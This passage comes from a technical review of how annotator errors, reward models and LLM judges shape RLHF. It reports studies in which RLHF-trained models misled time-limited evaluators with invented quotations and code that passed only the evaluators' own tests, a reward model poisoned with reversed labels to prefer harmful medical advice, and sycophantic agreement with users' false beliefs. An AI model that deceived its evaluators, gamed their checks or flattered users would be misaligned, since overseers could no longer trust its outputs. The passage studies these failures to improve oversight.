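Few real pairs have even ten labels, so random errors mostly cancel across similar pairs instead of within one. Learning across pairs also makes systematic errors worse, because the reward model learns what the chosen answers have in common. If annotators tend to prefer confident answers, the model can learn that preference and apply it to questions no annotator saw. Random errors have no shared pattern to learn, but they can still do harm when the data contains few similar pairs. If there are only three pairs about a rare drug and each label has a 25% chance of being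 accidentally wrong, at least two of the three will be wrong about 16% of the time.

### What optimisation adds

Training against a reward model can turn a mild preference into a near certainty. The effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 20% of the model's answers are confident and wrong, and the reward model always scores those above the correct ones. The selected answer is then wrong unless all $n$ answers are correct, so the chance of a wrong answer is $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 59% for the best of 4 and 97% for the best of 16.

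A reward model that is usually right can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose it scores 90% of the wrong answers below every correct one, but scores the other 10%, which make up 2% of all answers, above everything else.

| Answers sampled | Wrong, if the reward model prefers every wrong answer | Wrong, if it prefers only a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 8% |
| 16 | 97% | 28% |
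| 64 | Nearly 100% | 73% |

A developer who tested this second reward model with four answers would see errors fall by more than half and might well decide to sample more answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for this effect. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer is wrong and 0 if it isn't, and let $U$ be the share of the model's own answers that score no higher than this one. Selecting the best of $n$ changes the rate of wrong answers by

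$$n\,\text{Cov}(g,\, U^{n-1})$$

where the covariance is over the answers the model would ordinarily give. The power of $U$ explains the table. With 16 answers, a middling answer has a $U^{15}$ of about 0.00003, while one at the 99th percentile has 0.86. What matters is which answers are at the very top, so a test that compares the average scores of right and wrong answers can miss the problem.

RLHF has a similar effect. At the optimum of the objective given earlier, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is now the gap in the first answer's favour and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalised. Suppose the language model starts out giving answer B in the simvastatin example nine times as often as answer A, and 65% of annotators prefer A. With a gap of 0.62 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor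 of about 490, and the model ends up giving A 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but the calculation shows how an answer preferred by a modest majority of annotators could become almost the only one users see. Random error matters less here because, even if it reduced the gap in favour of the right answer from 2.2 to 0.85, the model would still be nearly certain to give that answer.

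Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create one, and that there is almost nothing to amplify if the model is already confident in the correct answer. This is reassuring only when the optimisation is weak. If 1% of the model's answers are wrong and the reward model scores them above correct ones, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers gives a wrong one 15% of the time.

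The paper studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If a patient writes "I assume clarithromycin is fine with my simvastatin", an annotator who can't check this mistaken belief may reward an answer that agrees with it. In the paper's experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this shifted model behaviour in every setup tested. The paper derives the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. A penalty like this works only for a bias the developer has already identified.

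### When the reward model can't see what the specialist saw

A reward model can be wrong even when every label is correct. Suppose patients ask whether they can take clarithromycin for a chest infection, and a pharmacist compares a "yes" with a "no" while looking at each patient's list of medicines. In 30% of cases the list includes simvastatin, and she rightly prefers the "no"; in the rest she prefers the "yes". If the developer trains the reward model on the question and the two answers but leaves out the list, the model that best fits her labels will score "yes" 0.85 above "no" for everybody, including the patients whom the antibiotic could harm. Collecting more of the same labels would produce the same score.

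Adding the list to the reward model's input fixes this only if the model can identify the interaction between the two drugs. A reward model built on a small language model may never have learned that clarithromycin stops the body from breaking down simvastatin. With enough labels it could memorise this pair, but that would not teach it to recognise the same kind of interaction between two other drugs. Before paying for more specialist labels, a developer should therefore check that the reward model receives the information the specialists used and can learn from it.

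### Evaluators misled after RLHF

In theory, a model trained on the approval of people who can't fully check its work may learn to impress them rather than do the work well. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when people see only part of what a model does, RLHF will under certain conditions produce a model that makes its performance look better than it is, takes extra steps to make an impression, or both.

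Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators and two small models with 7 billion parameters each. In a question-answering task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, a DeepSeek coding model wrote Python programs. The researchers could check the evaluators' verdicts because three to five people without a time limit had settled the answer to each question, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

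The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. A correct verdict on an answer paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50, while a correct, fully confident verdict on a program paid $9. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions for each task, without knowing which model had produced each output.

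The question-answering evaluators had access to the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators lacked time rather than training, but the effect was probably similar to a lack of expertise, since they had to rely partly on how convincing the model's argument was.

The researchers tried two reward models for question answering. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

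| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before RLHF | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only cases that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after RLHF. With the task-specific reward, their verdicts on two-option questions were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

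After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more believable quotations and statistics, and it contradicted itself less when it argued for a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The evaluators don't seem to have made less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

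As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for correct outputs and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found a different explanation for much of this. The reward models for question answering never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but couldn't check whether it was correct. The training code also shortened the passage given to the language model. By GPT-4o's estimate, in about 88% of cases the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so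 the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the new model but again cut the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

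*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original team says it withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either. The team adds that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software. The first point is reasonable, and a reward model without the passage is quite a good stand-in for a generalist judging a medical answer. But a language model that answers a question about simvastatin has usually seen the drug label in training, so cutting the passage made the task unlike the cases that matter most here.

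Chandna and colleagues either restored the passage to both the language model and the reward model or removed it from both, so it is unclear how much each fault contributed. The most informative experiment would use a language model that can read the passage and a reward model that can't. They also didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the task-specific reward. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. The programming result is therefore more reliable, although it comes from ten students and a 2024 model. The critics don't dispute the general risk, but they question how much of it the original experiment measured.

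### A thousand reversed labels

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, further trained an open reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which they had labelled the harmful answer as the better one. The model came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and was built on Llama 3.1 8B. The two answers in a pair were of similar length and hedged about equally, so the reward model couldn't easily tell them apart by style. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The sound answer is to have a medical professional see the child that day. The harmful one, which many generalists would find sensible, is that there is usually no need to rush to hospital.

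The researchers tested the reward model on 799 new pairs that a different language model had written, covering eight fields. Before the extra training, it never scored the harmful answer higher. Afterwards it did so in 99% of the medical pairs and 86.0% of the pairs from the other seven fields, ranging from 55% for relationships to 100% for safety in the home, with law at 97%. Its score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, fell from 83.8 to 78.5, which was still slightly above the score of an unmodified model from the same family. A developer who looked only at this overall score could easily have kept the model, but its score on the safety part of the test fell by 11 points, which is a clearer warning.

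Puri and Prakash deliberately reversed every label, which no ordinary group of annotators would do. Their result is therefore an outer limit on the harm annotators could do with 1,000 pairs, not an estimate of the harm they actually do. In the Bradley-Terry fit, when no label favours the sound answer, $p$ is 0 and no finite gap fits best, so the scores keep moving apart until training stops. When 35% of labels favour it, the gap settles at -0.62, and the other pairs in an ordinary dataset, most of them correctly labelled, push the gap the other way. A version with a tenth or a third of the labels reversed would have been more useful for judging real annotation, but the experiment didn't include one.

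In the control, which may be closer to everyday annotation, Puri and Prakash took 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound, and labelled the politer one as better. The resulting reward model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs overall and in 22% of the medical ones, although its extra training had included no harmful answers. The researchers noticed that the polite answers also tended to be less specific, and that the harmful answers in the test were more reassuring. A preference for pleasant answers can therefore do some harm even when annotators never choose a wrong one. But this too was a single run, with data far more uniform than a developer would normally use.

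The same reversed pairs had less effect on language models trained on them with DPO than on reward models. Across all eight fields, the share of pairs in which Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmful answer a higher probability per token rose from 25% to 67%, while the reward model built on it scored the harmful answer higher in 88% of pairs. For Qwen3-8B, the language model's share rose only from 22.5% to 30%. Neither language model gave a clearly harmful reply when the researchers asked it general open-ended questions. Nobody trained a language model with the corrupted reward model, so it is still an inference that the reward model's preferences would affect the answers users receive.

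### Weighting labels by reliability

In the calculations so far, every label counts equally. A developer who knows that some annotators are better judges than others can put that into the formula:

$$P_k(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\alpha_k\,(r_A - r_B)\right)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the reliability of annotator $k$. Daniels-Koch and Freedman used this formula to simulate annotators, but now training has to find the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. Suppose four generalists with a reliability of 0.2 choose answer A in the simvastatin pair, and a pharmacist with a reliability of 3 chooses B. With equal weights, the best fit puts A ahead by ln(4), or 1.39. With the reliabilities in the formula, it puts B ahead by about 0.60. The generalists' labels still count, but each starts with a fifteenth of the influence of the pharmacist's label.

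Under this formula, annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs. An annotator with a reliability of 0.5 is right 62% of the time when the true gap in quality is 1 and 82% of the time when it is 3. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses the formula to argue for comparing answers to different questions, because two answers from one model to the same question tend to be similar in quality. This should help with random error, but a wider gap in quality doesn't help an annotator who judges answers by appearance.

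Other methods assume that annotators report the wrong choice at a fixed rate, however obvious the pair is. If annotator $k$ reports the intended choice with probability $q_k$, the formula becomes

$$P_k(A \text{ preferred to } B) = q_k\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This formula describes carelessness better than ignorance. An annotator with a $q_k$ of 0.8 chooses the better answer 64% of the time when the gap is 1, and only 80% of the time when it is 5. Under the earlier formula, an annotator with a reliability of 0.57 is also right 64% of the time at a gap of 1, but 95% of the time at a gap of 5.

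Correcting for random slips can strengthen a mistake that most annotators share. A developer who assumes that a quarter of labels are random slips would correct a 70% share for an answer to (0.70 - 0.25)/0.5, or 90%, which is the original figure from the start of this section. But if only 35% of labels favour the right answer because most annotators share a misconception, the same correction lowers the share to 20% and moves the gap from -0.62 to -1.39.

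Annotators' reliability is also hard to determine. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn it together with the reward. When an annotator's labels mostly agree with the current scores, training raises that annotator's reliability, $\alpha_k$. When the labels are unrelated to the scores, $\alpha_k$ tends towards zero, and when they consistently contradict the scores, it becomes negative, which reverses the labels. The method can therefore represent annotators who do worse than guessing, which the approaches to choosing annotators described earlier could not do.

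In tests with synthetic data, the method identified the correct direction of the preferences in about 99% of the settings in which reliable annotators were in the majority. On four simulated robot-control tasks with noisy or adversarial annotators, it produced better behaviour than PEBBLE, a standard method that weights all annotators equally, and than two methods designed to resist bad labels. These are good results for the problem the method addresses, but they don't show how much it would improve a chatbot's medical answers.

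The requirement that most annotators be reliable is hard to avoid, because reversing the sign of every score and every annotator's reliability leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. The labels alone therefore can't determine which version is true. The method starts by treating all annotators alike, so its early scores follow the larger group. In a batch of questions like the simvastatin one, where four generalists choose the appealing wrong answer and a pharmacist doesn't, it would rate the generalists as reliable and reverse the pharmacist's labels, whereas a majority vote would only outvote her. Gold questions would prevent this because their known answers determine which version is correct. Like Freedman and colleagues' method, this one gives each annotator a single reliability for all subjects.

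Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the idea to language models. They object that DPO usually treats pairs on which annotators disagree the same as pairs on which they all agree. Like Dawid and Skene's method, theirs estimates each annotator's error rates together with the true preferences, which can be A, B or a tie. An annotator's reliability score is the average of their rates of correct labels for these three cases. Someone who recognises 90% of the pairs where A is better, 90% of those where B is better and 30% of the ties would score 0.7. The method drops predicted ties and gives more weight in training to labels on which reliable annotators agree. But if most annotators share a misconception, they would again appear reliable.

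It may be better to estimate in advance what annotators are likely to know. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how closely an annotator's choice is expected to match their values, and its preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods. That shift is in the right direction for a generalist who would have chosen answer B if they had known about the interaction. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes interpreting evaluators' feedback using a model of what they believe the system is doing, though it also identifies cases in which their values remain ambiguous. Either approach could distort correct labels if its estimate of what annotators know is wrong.

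Some of the uncertainty comes from the pairwise format. If 70% of labels favour answer A, each annotator may slightly prefer A, or 70% of annotators may always choose it while the rest never do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when annotators differ in this way, pairwise choices alone aren't enough to identify the underlying mix of preferences, and that doing so requires annotators to rank at least three answers. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, but many later datasets contain only pairs.

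Developers can also use unreliable comparisons to improve the training examples. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable annotators using small language models and people working under time limits. They found that repeatedly correcting the labels was more useful than preference optimisation in these conditions.

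## Testing a trained judge against specialists

The most direct way to check a trained judge, whether a reward model or a prompted model, is to compare its verdicts with specialists' verdicts. An overall benchmark score is a poor substitute, because the reward model that Puri and Prakash trained on reversed medical labels scored about as well on a standard test as an unmodified one.

### The test procedure

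Specialists first label pairs that were not in the judge's training data but contain the same kinds of questions and answers it will mark. The developer should hold out whole topics as well as individual pairs. If the simvastatin pair was in the training data, a reworded test question about the same two drugs mostly measures memorization. As with gold questions, two specialists label each pair independently, but here the developer keeps both labels even when they differ, because the rate at which specialists agree will later serve as a standard.

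The developer then reports accuracy separately for each field, because a judge can score well overall while guessing in one field. Each field also needs enough pairs. A measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points with 100 pairs, and about four and a half with 400.

Accuracy means little without knowing how often specialists agree with one another. Suppose each specialist picks the better answer with probability $a$ and they make their mistakes independently. Two of them then agree with probability

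$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If two specialists agree 75% of the time, the accuracy $a$ of each is about 85%. A judge that never made a mistake would therefore match a single specialist's labels only 85% of the time, and a judge that matched them 75% of the time would be about as accurate as one specialist. For a fair comparison, the judge's agreement should also be measured against a single specialist. The second judge would match the majority verdict of three specialists about 81% of the time, and comparing that with the specialists' 75% agreement with each other would make the judge look more accurate than the specialists.

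In the last step, the developer rewrites the answers so that only their confidence, length or format changes. For the simvastatin pair, the developer writes a hesitant version of answer A ("I'm not certain, but I think you can take these together") and a confident version of answer B ("Don't take these together"). A pharmacist should check the new versions, because changing "may raise" to "raises" can change a fact as well as the tone.

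Suppose a reward model scores the original A, which is confident, 0.8 above the original B, which is hesitant. When the tones are swapped, it scores A 1.2 below B. Let $c$ be A's advantage in content and $t$ the advantage of a confident tone. Then $c + t = 0.8$ and $c - t = -1.2$, so $c$ is -0.2 and $t$ is 1.0. The reward model slightly favours B's content, but the effect of tone is five times as large in this pair. Averaging $t$ over a few hundred pairs shows how much the reward model relies on tone in general, and the same method works for length and format.

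A second model judge can't replace the specialists here. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several models whether summaries were supported by the articles they came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters had agreed with one another 73% of the time. Yet none of the models matched the human labels in more than 74% of cases. Gehrmann attributes the two models' agreement to their reliance on similar features in the text, so one would tend to approve the other's mistakes.

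### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports an early version of this comparison. The researchers wrote 25 questions on dietetics and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field. GPT-4, acting as the judge, also chose the better answer to every question. The researchers later gave the same questions to ten lay users per field, recruited online. They also tried a prompt that told the judge to act as an expert in the field.

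| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with expert persona and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Judge and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Judge with expert persona and lay users | 76% | 76% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |

The persona moved the judge towards the specialists and away from the lay users, but probably not far. All eight figures for the judge are multiples of 4%, as they would be if the researchers counted 25 questions per field rather than 250 individual answers. If so, the persona changed the result by one question in each field, and the gap between lay users and specialists was four questions in dietetics and five in mental health. The researchers report that gap as highly significant, but ten people's answers to the same 25 questions are not 250 independent observations.

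In explaining their choices, specialists objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems, repeated details from the answers and treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one. The psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time on questions about accuracy alone, but 60% of the time on which answer was better overall. Each category had only about ten questions, but the gap suggests that GPT-4 and the psychologists disagreed partly about what matters in an answer.

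Szymanski and colleagues had predicted that GPT-4 would match lay users more closely, reasoning that developers mostly train models on lay users' preferences. The result fits that prediction, but GPT-4 could also have sided with lay users because neither knew enough to spot the errors, or because both liked detail for unrelated reasons. Both may also have favoured the answers of the newer model, GPT-4o. To show that the labels were responsible, the experiment would have needed two judges that differed only in who labelled their training data, but it had only one judge.

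### A survey of scientists

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) involved far more specialists. The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses about the puzzle each paper addressed, without showing them the authors' own hypotheses. They asked each preprint's authors to rate five of the models' hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. About 6% of those invited took part. The 6,749 participants produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings, after the researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension test or answered carelessly.

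Three model judges rated the same ideas with the same instructions. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' was at most 0.35, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The best of the three could search the web. The judges rated nearly every idea slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme ratings barely helped.

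Bao and colleagues also paired ideas that the same scientist had rated differently, and tested three leading reward models on 5,000 of these pairs. The reward models picked the scientist's preferred idea between 47% and 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. The model judges did even worse when they marked each idea separately and the researchers compared the marks, probably because they often gave both ideas the same mark. When asked directly which idea was better, they agreed with the scientist between 53% and 61% of the time. On novelty, the judge with web search improved from 43% with separate marks to 61% with the direct question. But the judges' answers to the direct question also changed when the researchers reworded it without altering its meaning.

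The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, as a reward model on the scientists' ratings. On held-out pairs in biology, it was right 69% of the time on novelty, 67% on probability and 62% on feasibility. In chemistry, which supplied only 3% of the preprints, a model trained on that field alone scored 48% on feasibility. Specialist labels therefore seem to help a judge predict specialists' ratings, provided there are enough labels.

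Bao and colleagues compare these results with peer reviewers, who agreed on which of two conference submissions was better 61% of the time. This comparison doesn't show that the trained model is a better judge than a scientist. The reviewers assessed whole papers, many in computer science, and the two scores in a comparison often came from different people, one of whom might have been stricter. Both ratings in a survey pair come from the same scientist, which removes that source of noise. Even on the reviewers' own task, the earlier formula implies that a judge without errors would match one reviewer about 73% of the time, so a judge could make some mistakes and still score above 61%. A fairer comparison would be with a second scientist in the same field rating the same ideas.

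The scientists were also biased toward ideas that resembled the hypotheses in their own papers. They were more willing to adopt these ideas, even after the researchers controlled for the scientists' ratings of the ideas' quality. Similarity ranged from 0 for unrelated wording to 1 for identical meaning. When an idea was 0.2 closer to a scientist's own hypothesis, the scientist rated it about 0.7 points higher on probability and 0.6 lower on novelty, and willingness to adopt it rose by about 0.26 beyond what those ratings explained.

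Some of this may be sound judgement, since authors often have evidence for their hypotheses. But a reward model trained on such ratings can learn to favour the field's existing views, and this would count as accuracy on the test because the held-out ratings share the bias. Nobody ran experiments to check which hypotheses were true. A developer who wants to test for truth should avoid asking authors to judge rivals to their own work, or at least add a second specialist with no stake in the answer.

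### A test for legal judges

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions, with tasks ranging from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer, and about 30 language models wrote candidate answers. The researchers used simple rules to score answers to three kinds of question, such as predicting the length of a criminal sentence. For the rest, about 86% of the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the answers against the rubric. The researchers then paired answers with clearly different scores, and five master's students in law checked which was better. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the student agreed with the automatic scores.

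Gemini's marks were used in place of a lawyer's until a student reviewed them, and they sometimes influenced the review. For the drafting tasks, the students also saw the model's reasons for its scores, because the documents were long. As in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people who read a model's reasoning first may find it harder to disagree.

Dropping the disagreements makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes the most revealing cases. Suppose Gemini picks the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs, and the students are right 80% of the time whether or not Gemini is. They confirm 64 of its correct choices and 4 of its mistakes, so 94% of the 68 surviving labels are right. But the filter also removes the 16 pairs in which a student would have corrected Gemini, so a judge that shares Gemini's misconceptions is never tested on those pairs.

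Large general-purpose models did best. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the recorded answer 86.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 83.7%. The best dedicated reward models scored about 78%, including one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family that had scored near chance on the scientists' ratings. Legal answers with a clear rubric are probably easier to rank than research ideas, so a judge's score in one field does little to predict its score in another. Even within law, GPT-5.5 scored 93% on questions of legal knowledge but 73% on decisions such as sentencing.

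Huang and colleagues also checked whether judges that scored higher on LegalRewardBench picked better answers. A small language model wrote four answers to each question from two other legal benchmarks, and ten judges each picked one answer per question. Ranking the judges by the quality of their picks gave almost the same order as ranking them by LegalRewardBench score. But the best judge raised the answers' average score only from 51.0 to 54.3, and the worst slightly lowered it.

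To see whether legal training data would help, the researchers built about 39,000 pairs of answers, mostly from exam questions. GPT-5.2 marked six answers to each question against the reference answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair. The researchers trained two open models on these pairs, each once as a judge that writes out its verdict and once as a reward model that gives a score.

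| Judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without legal training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Trained to write a verdict | 79.0% | 70.8% |
| Trained to give a score | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Prompted, with the reference answer supplied | 82.3% | 71.1% |

Training raised the older model's score by five to seven points, but raised the newer one's by only three points in one form and lowered it in the other. Supplying the reference answer improved both models without any training, and raised Claude Opus 4.7 to 91.8%. Part of this gain arises because the rubrics behind the benchmark's labels were based on the reference answers.

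The experiment tests labels from GPT-5.2, and nobody with legal training compared the answers. GPT-5.2 could see the reference answer, which should have prevented many legal errors. Pairing the best and worst of six answers also produces fairly easy comparisons, which may teach a judge little about close cases. It is unknown whether 39,000 comparisons by practising lawyers would do better, and they would cost about $720,000 at the specialist rate used earlier.

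### Agreement with the user

A judge can also prefer an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) looked for this in existing preference data. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset using 23 features, such as whether an answer was more truthful or matched the user's views. A statistical model then used those features to predict which answer the annotators had chosen, and was right 71% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

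Sharma and colleagues next used the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI labels, to select answers and to train a model. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model was scoring. With this request, the reward model selected more truthful answers, so it could already identify some true answers that it didn't normally reward.

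*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis by researchers at Meta, found a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. The researchers had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which annotators chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

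| Pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

Much of the preference is for agreeing with users who are right. Chatbot Arena is an exception, perhaps because its users judge answers to their own questions, so someone with a mistaken belief also decides whether a correction is an improvement. Annotators for Community Alignment come from five countries and took part in a project designed to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on whom a developer asks and how. Their grader matched human labels about 92% of the time in validation, but it could still misjudge specialised claims.

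If patients are usually right about their medicines, a pharmacist who always chooses the correct answer will usually choose the one that agrees with the patient. As with the missing list of medicines in the earlier example, a reward model that can't check the patients' claims may then learn to favour agreement, even though the labels contain no errors.

The Meta researchers found two other sources of inappropriate agreement. They trained a small model with rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness, and compared it with models whose rubrics played down those values. After 1,000 steps, stressing the values had produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Across 14 models, putting a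 profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points without any further training.

### Why judges disagree with specialists

These results leave at least four possible explanations for a judge's errors. The judge may have learned generalists' preferences from their labels, it may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, its prompt may specify the wrong criteria, or it may have picked up a bias from other training data.

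There is good evidence that missing knowledge explains some errors in law. With the reference answer supplied, Claude Opus 4.7 made about 38% fewer errors and GPT-5.2 about 42% fewer, though the benchmark's design exaggerates the benefit. But knowledge wasn't sufficient. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, beat the general Qwen3-8B by seven points on questions of legal knowledge but lost to it by almost 16 on drafting. The best judge also remained far from the scientists' ratings even with web search.

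A judge can also make an error despite having learned the relevant fact. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which a simple statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with a false belief 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers who ran the experiment traced this to late stages of the models' processing, which overrode learned facts, so teaching a judge more facts would do little to prevent that kind of error.

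Studies that changed the prompt but kept the same judge show that prompts matter. In the survey of scientists, asking for a direct comparison instead of separate marks added 18 points on novelty for one judge, and the request for truthfulness changed what Claude 2's reward model selected. But the expert persona had little effect on Szymanski and colleagues' judge, and asking models to write their own legal rubrics first had mixed effects, with Kimi K2.5 losing almost nine points.

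Bias from other training data is harder to isolate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that agreeing with the user is one case of a general tendency to revise answers based on whatever is in the prompt. When a prompt also included a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models more often sided with the source, whereas a model trained purely to please its user should have sided with the user more often. If the argument is right, suppressing this general tendency could make a judge less responsive to evidence, such as a drug label placed in its prompt.

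The remaining possible cause of the judge's errors is the labels themselves. The reversed-label experiment shows that labels can change what a reward model prefers, and the survey of scientists shows that specialists' ratings can improve its predictions of other specialists' ratings. Neither shows how much of an existing judge's error comes from generalists' labels. Those labels are a plausible cause and fit Szymanski and colleagues' results, but the evidence for missing knowledge and for prompts is stronger because researchers have varied those directly.

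### An experiment to separate the causes

A developer could separate the explanations by having generalists and specialists independently label the same pairs, say 2,000 about medicines. The developer would then train two judges from the same language model with the same settings, one on each set of labels. The starting model should have had only pre-training, because a finished chatbot has already learned from somebody's preferences. A third copy, given a few examples of how to record a verdict, shows which answers the model picks before it learns from either group.

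Other specialists label 400 test pairs. Each judge marks the pairs with and without a reference answer, under two differently worded prompts, and again after the developer swaps the tone of the two answers. The developer repeats the training several times to rule out chance differences between runs.

| Main cause of the errors | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Generalists' labels | The judge trained on specialists' labels does much better without a reference answer, and tone affects it less |
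| Missing knowledge | Both trained judges make similar errors, and the reference answer removes most of them |
| The prompt | Rewording the prompt changes accuracy more than changing the labels does |
| Other training data | The third copy already makes the errors, and neither set of labels removes them |

At the rates used earlier, the training labels would cost about $47,000, and two specialist labels for each test pair another $15,000. These labels would be enough to detect a ten-point difference between the judges, but not a two-point difference. The causes may also combine. Specialists' labels might help only when the model has enough information about pharmacology to infer the reasons for the specialists' choices. If so, giving both trained judges the reference answer would widen the gap between them. Running the experiment with a small and a large model would help show whether this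 happens.
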